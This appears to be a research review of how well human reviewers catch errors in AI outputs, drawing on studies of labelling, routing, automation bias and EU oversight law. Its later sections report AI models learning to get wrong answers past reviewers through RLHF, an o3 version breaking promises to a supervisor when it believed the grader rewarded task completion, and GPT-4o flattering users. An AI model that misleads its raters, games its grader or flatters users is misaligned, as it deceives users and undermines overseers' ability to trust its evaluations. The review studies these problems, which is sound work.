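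Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers barely changed individuals' mistakes but reduced the group's. When 20% of test items were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and groups who gave probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging probabilities takes into account how sure each person is, which is lost in a vote. If four people are 90% sure that a cell is cancerous and five put the chance at 40%, the vote is five to four for "normal", but the average probability of cancer is 62%.

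### Correcting the group's average

The largest improvement came from correcting these probabilities after people had given them. The correction, called recalibration, uses the formula

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f(p) is the corrected one. The formula turns the probability into log odds, multiplies them by α and adds β. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the test items, whose right answers they knew, and applied them to all the other images.

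For example, with made-up values of 2 for α and 2.25 for β, an average of 36% becomes 75%, while an average of 10% stays at about 10%. Roughly this correction suited the data. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the images with group averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous, while none of those with the lowest averages were. Recalibration moved many of the images in the 29% to 43% range above 50%, so that they counted as flagged, and left those with the lowest averages below 50%.

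When 20% of the test items were cancerous, recalibrating the group's average reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 58%. Epping and colleagues suggest this happened because each person saw too few test items for a stable correction.

There may be a second reason. Someone who finds a cell slightly suspicious, and knows that most cells are normal, should give a probability well below 50%. If nine people independently have the same suspicion, their combined evidence is much stronger, but the average of their answers is no higher than any one answer. Only a correction applied to the average can take account of their agreement.

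The 9% result came from applying both corrections, first for each person and then for the group. The study did not test the group correction alone, so it doesn't show whether the individual correction is needed.

Changing the cut-off is simpler than recalibrating and might work almost as well. With a positive α, the formula changes which images fall above 50% but not their order. In the made-up example, flagging every image with an original average above 24.5% gives the same result as recalibrating the averages and flagging everything above 50%. The employer needs a set of test items to work out where to put the cut-off.

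The researchers also trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them on images not used in training. The models largely reproduced the errors of the people who labelled their training data. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels themselves. Among the models trained on labels from groups with 20% cancerous test items, those trained on the recalibrated averages missed the fewest cancerous cells. However, all the models' probabilities were less reliable than the labels they were trained on.

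Epping and co-author Duhaime work for Centaur Labs, the labelling company behind DiagnosUs, which benefits from evidence that its crowds can produce good labels. Random assignment and known answers leave less room for that interest to affect the main comparisons. The task is a bigger limitation for AI review. A cell is either cancerous or not, but a safety team may have no agreed answers for recalibrating its raters' judgements of a joke. Cancerous cells were also far more common in the study than dangerous commands are among an agent's permission prompts.

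### Planted cases

Test items can also help by making targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of displays. In some blocks, they mixed the 250 real displays with 50 extra ones that always contained a T, and showed students where the T was after each of these. Students then found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

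The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, and less often failed to look at the target at all, which may explain this difference.

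In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped even when students got no feedback. Across the groups with and without feedback, planting raised the share of the more frequently planted target that students found from 70.5% to 78.9%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect such targets more often. They still recommend feedback, because without it people never learn that they missed a planted target.

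An older experiment was less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted cases with double reading. Students searched simulated mammograms for fuzzy discs, which represented tumours, and had to ignore discs with sharp edges. In the double-reading condition, two students searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the planted-case condition, one student searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a tumour. The extra images raised the share with a tumour from 4% to 44%.

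The students given planted cases probably found more tumours, but their false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%. Their ability to tell tumours from background did not improve. Only 14 students did the initial searching, and none were radiologists, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a clinic.

Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a second reader and kept the workload equal. Becker and colleagues compared planted cases with no planted cases, and the students who got them had 20% more displays to search.

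The targets also differed in how easy they were to confuse with everything else. A T is hard to mistake for anything else once someone looks at it, but a fuzzy disc on a noisy background is easier to confuse with its surroundings. Planted cases make people readier to say yes, and this adds more false alarms when targets are easy to confuse. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 3, so bad items stand out clearly, and catches half of them. Lowering the threshold for flagging by one standard deviation raises the share caught from 50% to 84%, and false alarms rise only from 0.1% to 2.3%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, the same shift brings the same gain in catches but raises false alarms from 7% to 31%.

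Planted cases should therefore work better for clear-cut faults than for vague categories. Planted examples of harassment might mostly teach moderators to remove more borderline remarks. Planted commands that delete files could make an agent's user more alert to deletions, but they might still approve a command that sends a password to a stranger. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this because it planted only one dangerous command per session, to measure people rather than train them.

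Airports already use planted cases. Many countries require software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and reveals each fake as soon as the screener detects it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, but the performance data are secret.

An employer who plants many bad items for training needs a separate set to measure performance. Because of the prevalence effect, scores from the training set would overstate reviewers' performance on real work. Epping and colleagues recommend a second set in which bad items are as rare as they are in real work.

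### Choosing the reviewers

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and several attempts to make them search more carefully have failed to remove these extra misses. Becker and colleagues list experiments that forced people to wait before answering, showed them only half the display at a time, or used eye tracking to point out areas they had not yet looked at. In another experiment, people had to pick the item most like the target in every display, and the extra misses disappeared. The extra misses returned in a later study where people also had to say whether the item they picked was a target.

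Hiring people who already search well may be easier. Five short measures, including tests of visual memory and sustained attention, together explained more than half the variation in how well students in Peltier and Becker's study found rare targets. High scorers found more targets without raising more false alarms.

Most of that came from one measure, the students' accuracy on the same task when half the displays contained a target. This accuracy correlated with performance on rare targets at 0.67, which by itself accounts for about 45% of the variation. An employer might therefore predict reviewers' performance nearly as well from a short sample of the actual work, with half the items bad, as from a set of psychological tests. The students were searching for letters, so a work sample made up of long model answers would need to be tested separately.

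### Second opinions for selected items

Having several people review every item takes a lot of work, and most items don't need it. In the earlier example of a million AI outputs, reviewers caught 800 of the 1,000 bad ones but also flagged 19,980 acceptable ones. Suppose a second reviewer checks only the flagged outputs and a third breaks ties. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, false alarms fall to about 790, so roughly half of the final flags are correct instead of fewer than 4%. This takes about 40,500 extra reviews, or 4% more work. However, the final flags include slightly fewer bad outputs, 768 instead of 800, and nobody rechecks the 200 bad outputs that the first reviewer passed.

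Catching those 200 would require choosing some of the passed outputs for a second review. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a system Facebook built to decide when a post needs another reviewer. CLARA estimates how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake and can combine reviewers' verdicts with scores from software. It requests another review only when the estimated certainty of the result is too low, so it could request one when a lenient reviewer passes a post that the software scored as a likely violation.

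In actual use, CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. The published curve of accuracy against cost is weaker evidence than this saving because it came from simulated answers and mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledged that the system did not fully account for people's tendency to make mistakes on the same difficult items. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022), by Nguyen and colleagues, describes another system for combining reviewers' labels that Meta put into production after CLARA.

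*Venire* deals with disagreement among moderators rather than error. Koshy and colleagues trained a model to predict how each moderator on a team would judge a comment. Moderators review comments one at a time as usual, but the system recommends some for a panel. In the simulations, a second person judged each panel case and a third broke any tie.

The researchers first tested this on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They measured consistency as how often the final decision matched the majority of the five. The best method sent a comment to a panel when the first reviewer's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. With just over 30% of comments going to panels, decisions were about as consistent as when every comment went to one.

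In a more realistic test, paid online workers applied a rule against rudeness from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView to comments posted there. The model had only 3,280 training examples, each with one person's verdict. It had to send about 60% of comments to panels to match full panel review, so it avoided fewer second opinions than in the earlier test, around 40 per 100 comments.

Sending the most disputed comments to panels did not noticeably improve consistency. If moderators are split 60 to 40 on a comment, one moderator matches the majority 60% of the time and a panel of three 65%. Panels help much more when the first reviewer goes against an 80 to 20 majority, because two more reviewers will both side with the majority and overturn the decision 64% of the time. A team can still use panels on divisive cases to find where its rules are unclear.

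Six moderators also tried the system for about 20 minutes each on real comments from a forum they did not moderate. Most considered starting a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own view, which is when panels helped most in the simulations. The researchers have not reported using the system on a live forum. Panels would delay decisions there, and one moderator pointed out that nobody is still reading a post after three days.

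Evidence that panels agree with one another is also mixed. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites a study in which online juries were only as consistent as individuals. A perfectly consistent panel can still be wrong, and *Venire* rewards agreement with the majority even when the majority has overlooked something.

### A design tested on AI agents

Most of these designs have been tested only on images or posts. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people supervise AI agents in real work is only beginning, and most existing experiments use artificial tasks.

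*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test of review designs on agents. It reports three studies of how people check what an agent has done. With an ordinary display, which listed every step with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

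Saving time is useful, especially for someone who checks dozens of results a day. The extra confidence is a risk, because people who feel surer without being more accurate may check less next time. A company that asked only whether users liked the new interface would probably have concluded that it reduced mistakes.

The table lists what each design achieved in these studies. Its last column refers only to judging the work of an AI model or agent, not to labelling images to train a model.

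| Design | Mistakes it reduced | Cost | Tested on AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Misses and false alarms, if most people are usually right | At least one extra review per item | Not for catching rare bad outputs |
| Second reader for every item | Misses | Twice the reading, and more false alarms | No |
| Making half the test items bad | Misses | More false alarms, and a supply of known bad items | No |
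| Probabilities with a recalibrated group average | Misses | Nine judgements per image, plus test items | No |
| Planted targets | Misses of similar targets | 20% more items, and more false alarms if targets are easy to confuse | No |
| Selecting people by a work sample | Misses, judging by a correlation | A short test, and fewer eligible people | No |
| More reviews only when confidence is low (CLARA) | No separate figure, but up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting | Software that tracks each reviewer's mistakes | No |
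| Panels for selected cases (*Venire*) | Inconsistent decisions, in simulations | Second opinions on 30–60% of comments, and delay | No |
| Showing an agent's requirements and assumptions | None, but people found errors faster | Higher confidence without higher accuracy | Yes |

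## Does a human check help after an AI has judged the item?

Most of the designs in the table above add reviewers or make better use of them, but platforms have been moving toward having software judge every item first and a person review only some. Whether that person also sees the AI's verdict affects which mistakes they make.

### What screening leaves for people

When software decides the easy cases, people are left with the hard ones, so reviewers' error rate per item can rise even as the whole system makes fewer mistakes.

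Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this effect at Google DeepMind. They had an AI rater and paid online raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common answer became its verdict, and the share of runs that gave this answer became its confidence. The human raters decided by majority vote. Jain and colleagues then tried routing, in which people decide only the uncertain cases, here the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The mistake counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

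| Who decided | Mistakes on the 280 uncertain sentences | Mistakes on the other 1,638 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| People alone | 80 | 292 | 80.6% |
| Routing | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
| Routing, and people also saw evidence | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |

Total mistakes fell from 372 when raters judged every sentence to 205 when the AI handled the easy sentences and raters handled the uncertain ones. Raters were wrong about 19% of all the sentences but 29% of the uncertain ones, so an employer who tracked only their error rate would wrongly think they had got worse.

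Of those 205 mistakes, 125 were on sentences the AI was confident about. No person checked those sentences under this system, so better raters could not have caught the mistakes. A company would have to spot-check the AI's confident verdicts to find out how many are wrong.

Screening can also raise the share of disturbing material in the queue. In the earlier example of software that filters a model's outputs, it rose from 10% to 17%. But the effect depends on what the software removes. Meta (2026), in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI*, said that its AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people would keep the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Moderators might then see less violence overall, although the police reports probably involve some of the worst of it.

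Automation also creates new work. Vargas Penagos cites a study of Automoderator, a rule-based filter on Reddit. The filter made moderation more efficient, but volunteer moderators had to correct its mistakes, answer complaints about them and learn the technical skills to run it.

### How far Meta and TikTok have gone

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta said in March 2026 it would rely less on outside moderation firms, which have included Accenture. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models had already replaced about half of human reviews in 2025.

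In early tests, Meta's new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The average improvement across categories was much smaller. In November, Meta said that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, as Harrison Dupré reported. Meta did not say how many mistakes the systems or people made per 100 decisions.

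Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get wrongful removals corrected. Both accounts could be true, because systems can perform well on average but poorly in smaller languages. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. A group like this counts only the cases it learns about, so the rise may partly reflect more reporting.

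Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training or checking the models.

TikTok made a similar move in August 2025, when it put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk and said that automation already removed more than 85% of the posts taken down for breaking its rules. That figure is a share of removals, so it can't be compared with Meta's 50%, which is a share of review work. TikTok put the accuracy of its automated decisions at 97.6%.

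### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's decision without checking it enough. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

High agreement with an AI does not prove either bias, since a rater who follows a good AI will usually be right. A better test is to compare people who saw the AI's output with people who did not, using only the items the AI got wrong.

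Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 uncertain sentences, showing separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. Unaided raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right (86%), but clearly worse when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled raters.

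Raters who saw only search results and quotations from web pages scored 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A genuine quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments made little difference either way.

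Evidence stopped helping once the pool of raters had gained experience and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output with its confidence then reduced accuracy. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters who saw evidence took part later. Routing to experienced raters without any help reached 90.3% accuracy.

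In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested more of the judgements that AI safety work requires, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. Their 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, and groups of three decided each item by vote. Some raters saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with short explanations. Others worked through the task in parts, many of which Google's Gemini had already filled in. The figures for items the AI got right are calculated from the other published results.

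| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Unsafe agent plans recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item only | 62.5% | 76–78% | 36–37% | 89.7% |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| The task in parts, with the AI's answers | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They missed about 10% of the unsafe plans without help and 15% to 19% with it. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have chosen the third design, even though it made reviewers worse at catching unsafe plans.

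Raters also rarely used the alternatives they saw. In a lie detection test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three answers was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so something other than the ranking must have made its mistake convincing.

Automation bias may not explain the whole drop. Shi and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a randomised experiment. They also used a separate run of the model to define "wrong". In two of the factual tests, that run could search the web but the assistants could not, so some raters may have followed worse advice than the table implies. In one of those two tests, the three suggested answers reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points.

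### When routing to people works

Routing items to people avoids showing them the AI's verdict, but it helps only if they judge those items better than the AI does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Change from routing, compared with the better of the two |
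|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points on average |

In Jain and colleagues' study, people were right about 71% of the uncertain sentences and the AI about 61%. The researchers chose their confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported this result, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. In Xu and colleagues' study, people scored only 28% on the questions where the AI was least confident, while the AI scored 38%. Those questions were hard for everyone, so there was no reason to pass them to untrained raters. Showing these raters the AI's two most likely answers raised their score to 38%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions.

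People still know things that AI models do not. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always letting people overrule the AI would therefore have lowered accuracy slightly, while always trusting the right one of the two would have raised it to 78%. Mistakes also overlapped less between a person and a model than between two models, so a person was potentially a more useful second opinion than another model.

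It is hard to know when to ask a reviewer. When one of Sonnet's right answers is paired with one of its wrong answers, its stated confidence is higher for the right one only about 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and reviewers. Even when they chose the best rule for when to ask the reviewer in each combination after seeing the test results, the average gain was slightly negative.

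In 2024, before these experiments, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help reviewers by pointing out faults in code written by ChatGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### A success in breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening...* that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI support.

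The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to examine. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. This system reserved second readings for the women most likely to have cancer, whereas most second readings in normal double reading are of healthy women.

A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software could not clear anyone by itself. This differs from routing, where nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

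Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which the trial counted as missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the comparison group had 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 later, the published figures imply that an AI group of the same size would have about 95 found at screening and 23 later. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 21 additional cancers found at screening, not from the three fewer found later. Finding cancer earlier is often valuable, but some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

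Human review of AI outputs mostly lacks the conditions that helped in cancer screening. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Developers can therefore test a risk score against known outcomes. A safety team may never learn that a rater approved a subtly false answer. The screening readers were also specialists, while the experiments on AI outputs used online workers. Scammers also change their tactics to get past the software, a problem that cancer screening doesn't have.

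### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice when a system behaves abnormally, interpret its output and override it. They must stay alert to automation bias. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

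Vargas Penagos explains that Article 14 does not cover content moderation, although the European Commission could add it to the list of high-risk uses. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models do not require human involvement either. Most of the rating, red-teaming and agent approval described so far therefore falls outside Article 14, unless the AI is part of a high-risk system.

Data protection law goes further by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's top court ruled that a score can itself count as such a decision if it plays a determining role in the decision that follows. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Vargas Penagos argues that the rule does not require a person to review every moderation decision, because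 the Digital Services Act permits automated moderation with other safeguards.

One of those safeguards is the right to complain. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The Act does not require this for the original decision to remove a post. It is also unclear about how much of each complaint a supervisor must read.

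### Do these duties protect anyone?

Legal scholar Ben Green objects to duties of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then legitimise faulty systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say, and blame that employee when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works.

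The experiments on AI assistance support the first half of this argument. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw an AI's answers corrected about a fifth of its mistakes, fewer than they corrected unaided. These experiments did not test the second half, which is about how institutions behave.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, adds that oversight laws assume reviewers have enough time. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito's argument concerns fields such as patent examination, where an accountable person has to check every submission. A company that can send only selected cases to people is less constrained by reviewers' time.

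Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes beyond catching errors. Vargas Penagos cites UN and European human rights bodies that want people involved so that someone is accountable and users have a remedy. Accountability alone is a weak reason to put a person in the process, because the Digital Services Act already makes platforms answerable to regulators, as legal scholars Griffin and Stallman point out. Holding a moderator on a contractor's wages responsible is also a poor substitute for holding the company responsible.

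The case for human appeals is stronger. An appeal brings in someone who knows the context and has a reason to explain it, so the reviewer can get information the software did not have. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions users appealed, which shows that appeals correct many decisions even if the reviewers are imperfect. Green's objection matters less here because the reviewer is judging a specific complaint instead of monitoring a system that is usually right.

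However, appeals depend on someone noticing the mistake. A user whose post disappears can complain, but someone who receives a convincing false answer from a chatbot may never know it was false. For mistakes like that, a company could follow Green's proposal by planting known errors among the AI's verdicts and measuring how many of those items its reviewers judge correctly, with and without seeing the verdict.

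## Where does the comparison with content moderation fail?

A chatbot's convincing false answer can fool a paid rater as easily as it fools a user. Content moderators have this problem less often. They may misread a joke or miss the context of a quarrel, but ordinary people write most posts for each other, and a moderator who speaks the language can usually understand the posts. AI models, by contrast, write legal arguments and long computer programs that many of their reviewers could not have written themselves.

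### Work that reviewers cannot judge

Platforms send Tagalog comments to moderators who speak Tagalog. GlobalLogic, which rates answers from Google's Gemini models, used to have a similar safeguard. It told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) describes new rules that told raters not to skip such tasks, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know.

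Under this rule, someone rating an answer about drug doses can judge whether it is clear and well laid out, but not whether the dose is right. If the wrong answer is better written, it may get the better rating. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. That makes harm to Gemini less direct, but the measurements could still make Gemini appear to get better at medicine just because its prose had improved.

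Reviewers may also fail to check something important without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality.

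One program with a hidden fault added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults that had a usable result.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
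| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident as when they had fixed the fault.

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants had never tested anything specific to the task, often because they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Most participants had kept checking. The failures are also unlikely to have happened because faults were rare, since a third of the tasks had a hidden fault and another third had a visible one.

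Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants improved from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three solutions. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

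The 39% comes from short tasks with nothing at stake, and the share of faults that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the figure is not a general rate for coding agents. Evidence from real projects suggests that reviewers have plenty to catch. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that "vibe-coded" changes, in which developers leave the programming to an agent, introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone, based on automatic scans. Part of the gap may arise because people use agents for different kinds of project. The agents also rarely signalled uncertainty, which left users with few clues about where to look.

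Moderators practise their judgement all day, while people who delegate their programming to AI get less practice at programming. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to step in as the machine does more. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty". It is unclear how much this loss of practice contributes to missed faults, but reviewers' limited expertise makes much AI review harder than moderation research predicts.

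### Models that learn what reviewers approve

Platforms keep their detailed moderation rules secret partly to make them harder to evade. A developer who trains a model on preference labels can't keep the raters' standards secret from the model, because the training is meant to teach it those standards. Training makes approved answers more likely, including wrong answers whose mistakes the raters didn't notice, so a model can learn to get mistakes past raters without intending to deceive anyone. Most users never try to evade moderation, but this training can affect every answer a model writes.

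An early test of this used small models that are now far out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that models gave before and after RLHF. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often reviewers approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward used in training | Misses before RLHF | Misses after RLHF |
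|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, general chat preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Reviewers spent at least as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, so less effort does not explain the rise. Some of the later programs were wrong but passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reward had been designed to imitate reviewers, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

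The reading results are much weaker than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major flaws in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model did not have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give more convincing answers but not more accurate ones.

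Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers. The software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna's team said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team argued that real reviewers don't have time to read long sources either, and that many companies cut their training text short.

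The dispute suggests that RLHF is most likely to reward persuasion when the model cannot find the right answer and the reviewer cannot recognise it. A rater who scores only the parts of an answer they understand is in nearly the same position as that reviewer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn a high score. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy was then given a task that it could finish only by using a restricted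 tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

Højmark and colleagues report that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and both versions more often did what the grader was said to reward. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version already broke most of its promises before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour more than believing that it rewarded finishing.

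The grader in these documents was an automated scorer, so the experiment does not show that models learn to please human raters in particular. The tendency also grew on only some of the tasks, and versions of o3 with safety training might behave differently. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who uses reviews to decide whether a model is safe, because an honest model and one that is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty can get the same score. Moderators can mostly ignore an author's motive, since a post that follows the rules is acceptable regardless, but people often use a safety rater's approval as evidence about answers nobody will check.

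Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They have not measured this effect. Content moderation has no close parallel, because moderators' fatigue does not train users to write more persuasive posts.

### How far a mistake spreads

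A moderator's wrong decision mostly affects one post, whereas a mistake that most raters share can affect answers to people all over the world.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, but it did not measure how much each contributed. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

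OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent this. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor way to detect the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of it there too.

A reward can also affect a model's behaviour far outside the setting a developer designed it for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The reward for this personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting as with it.

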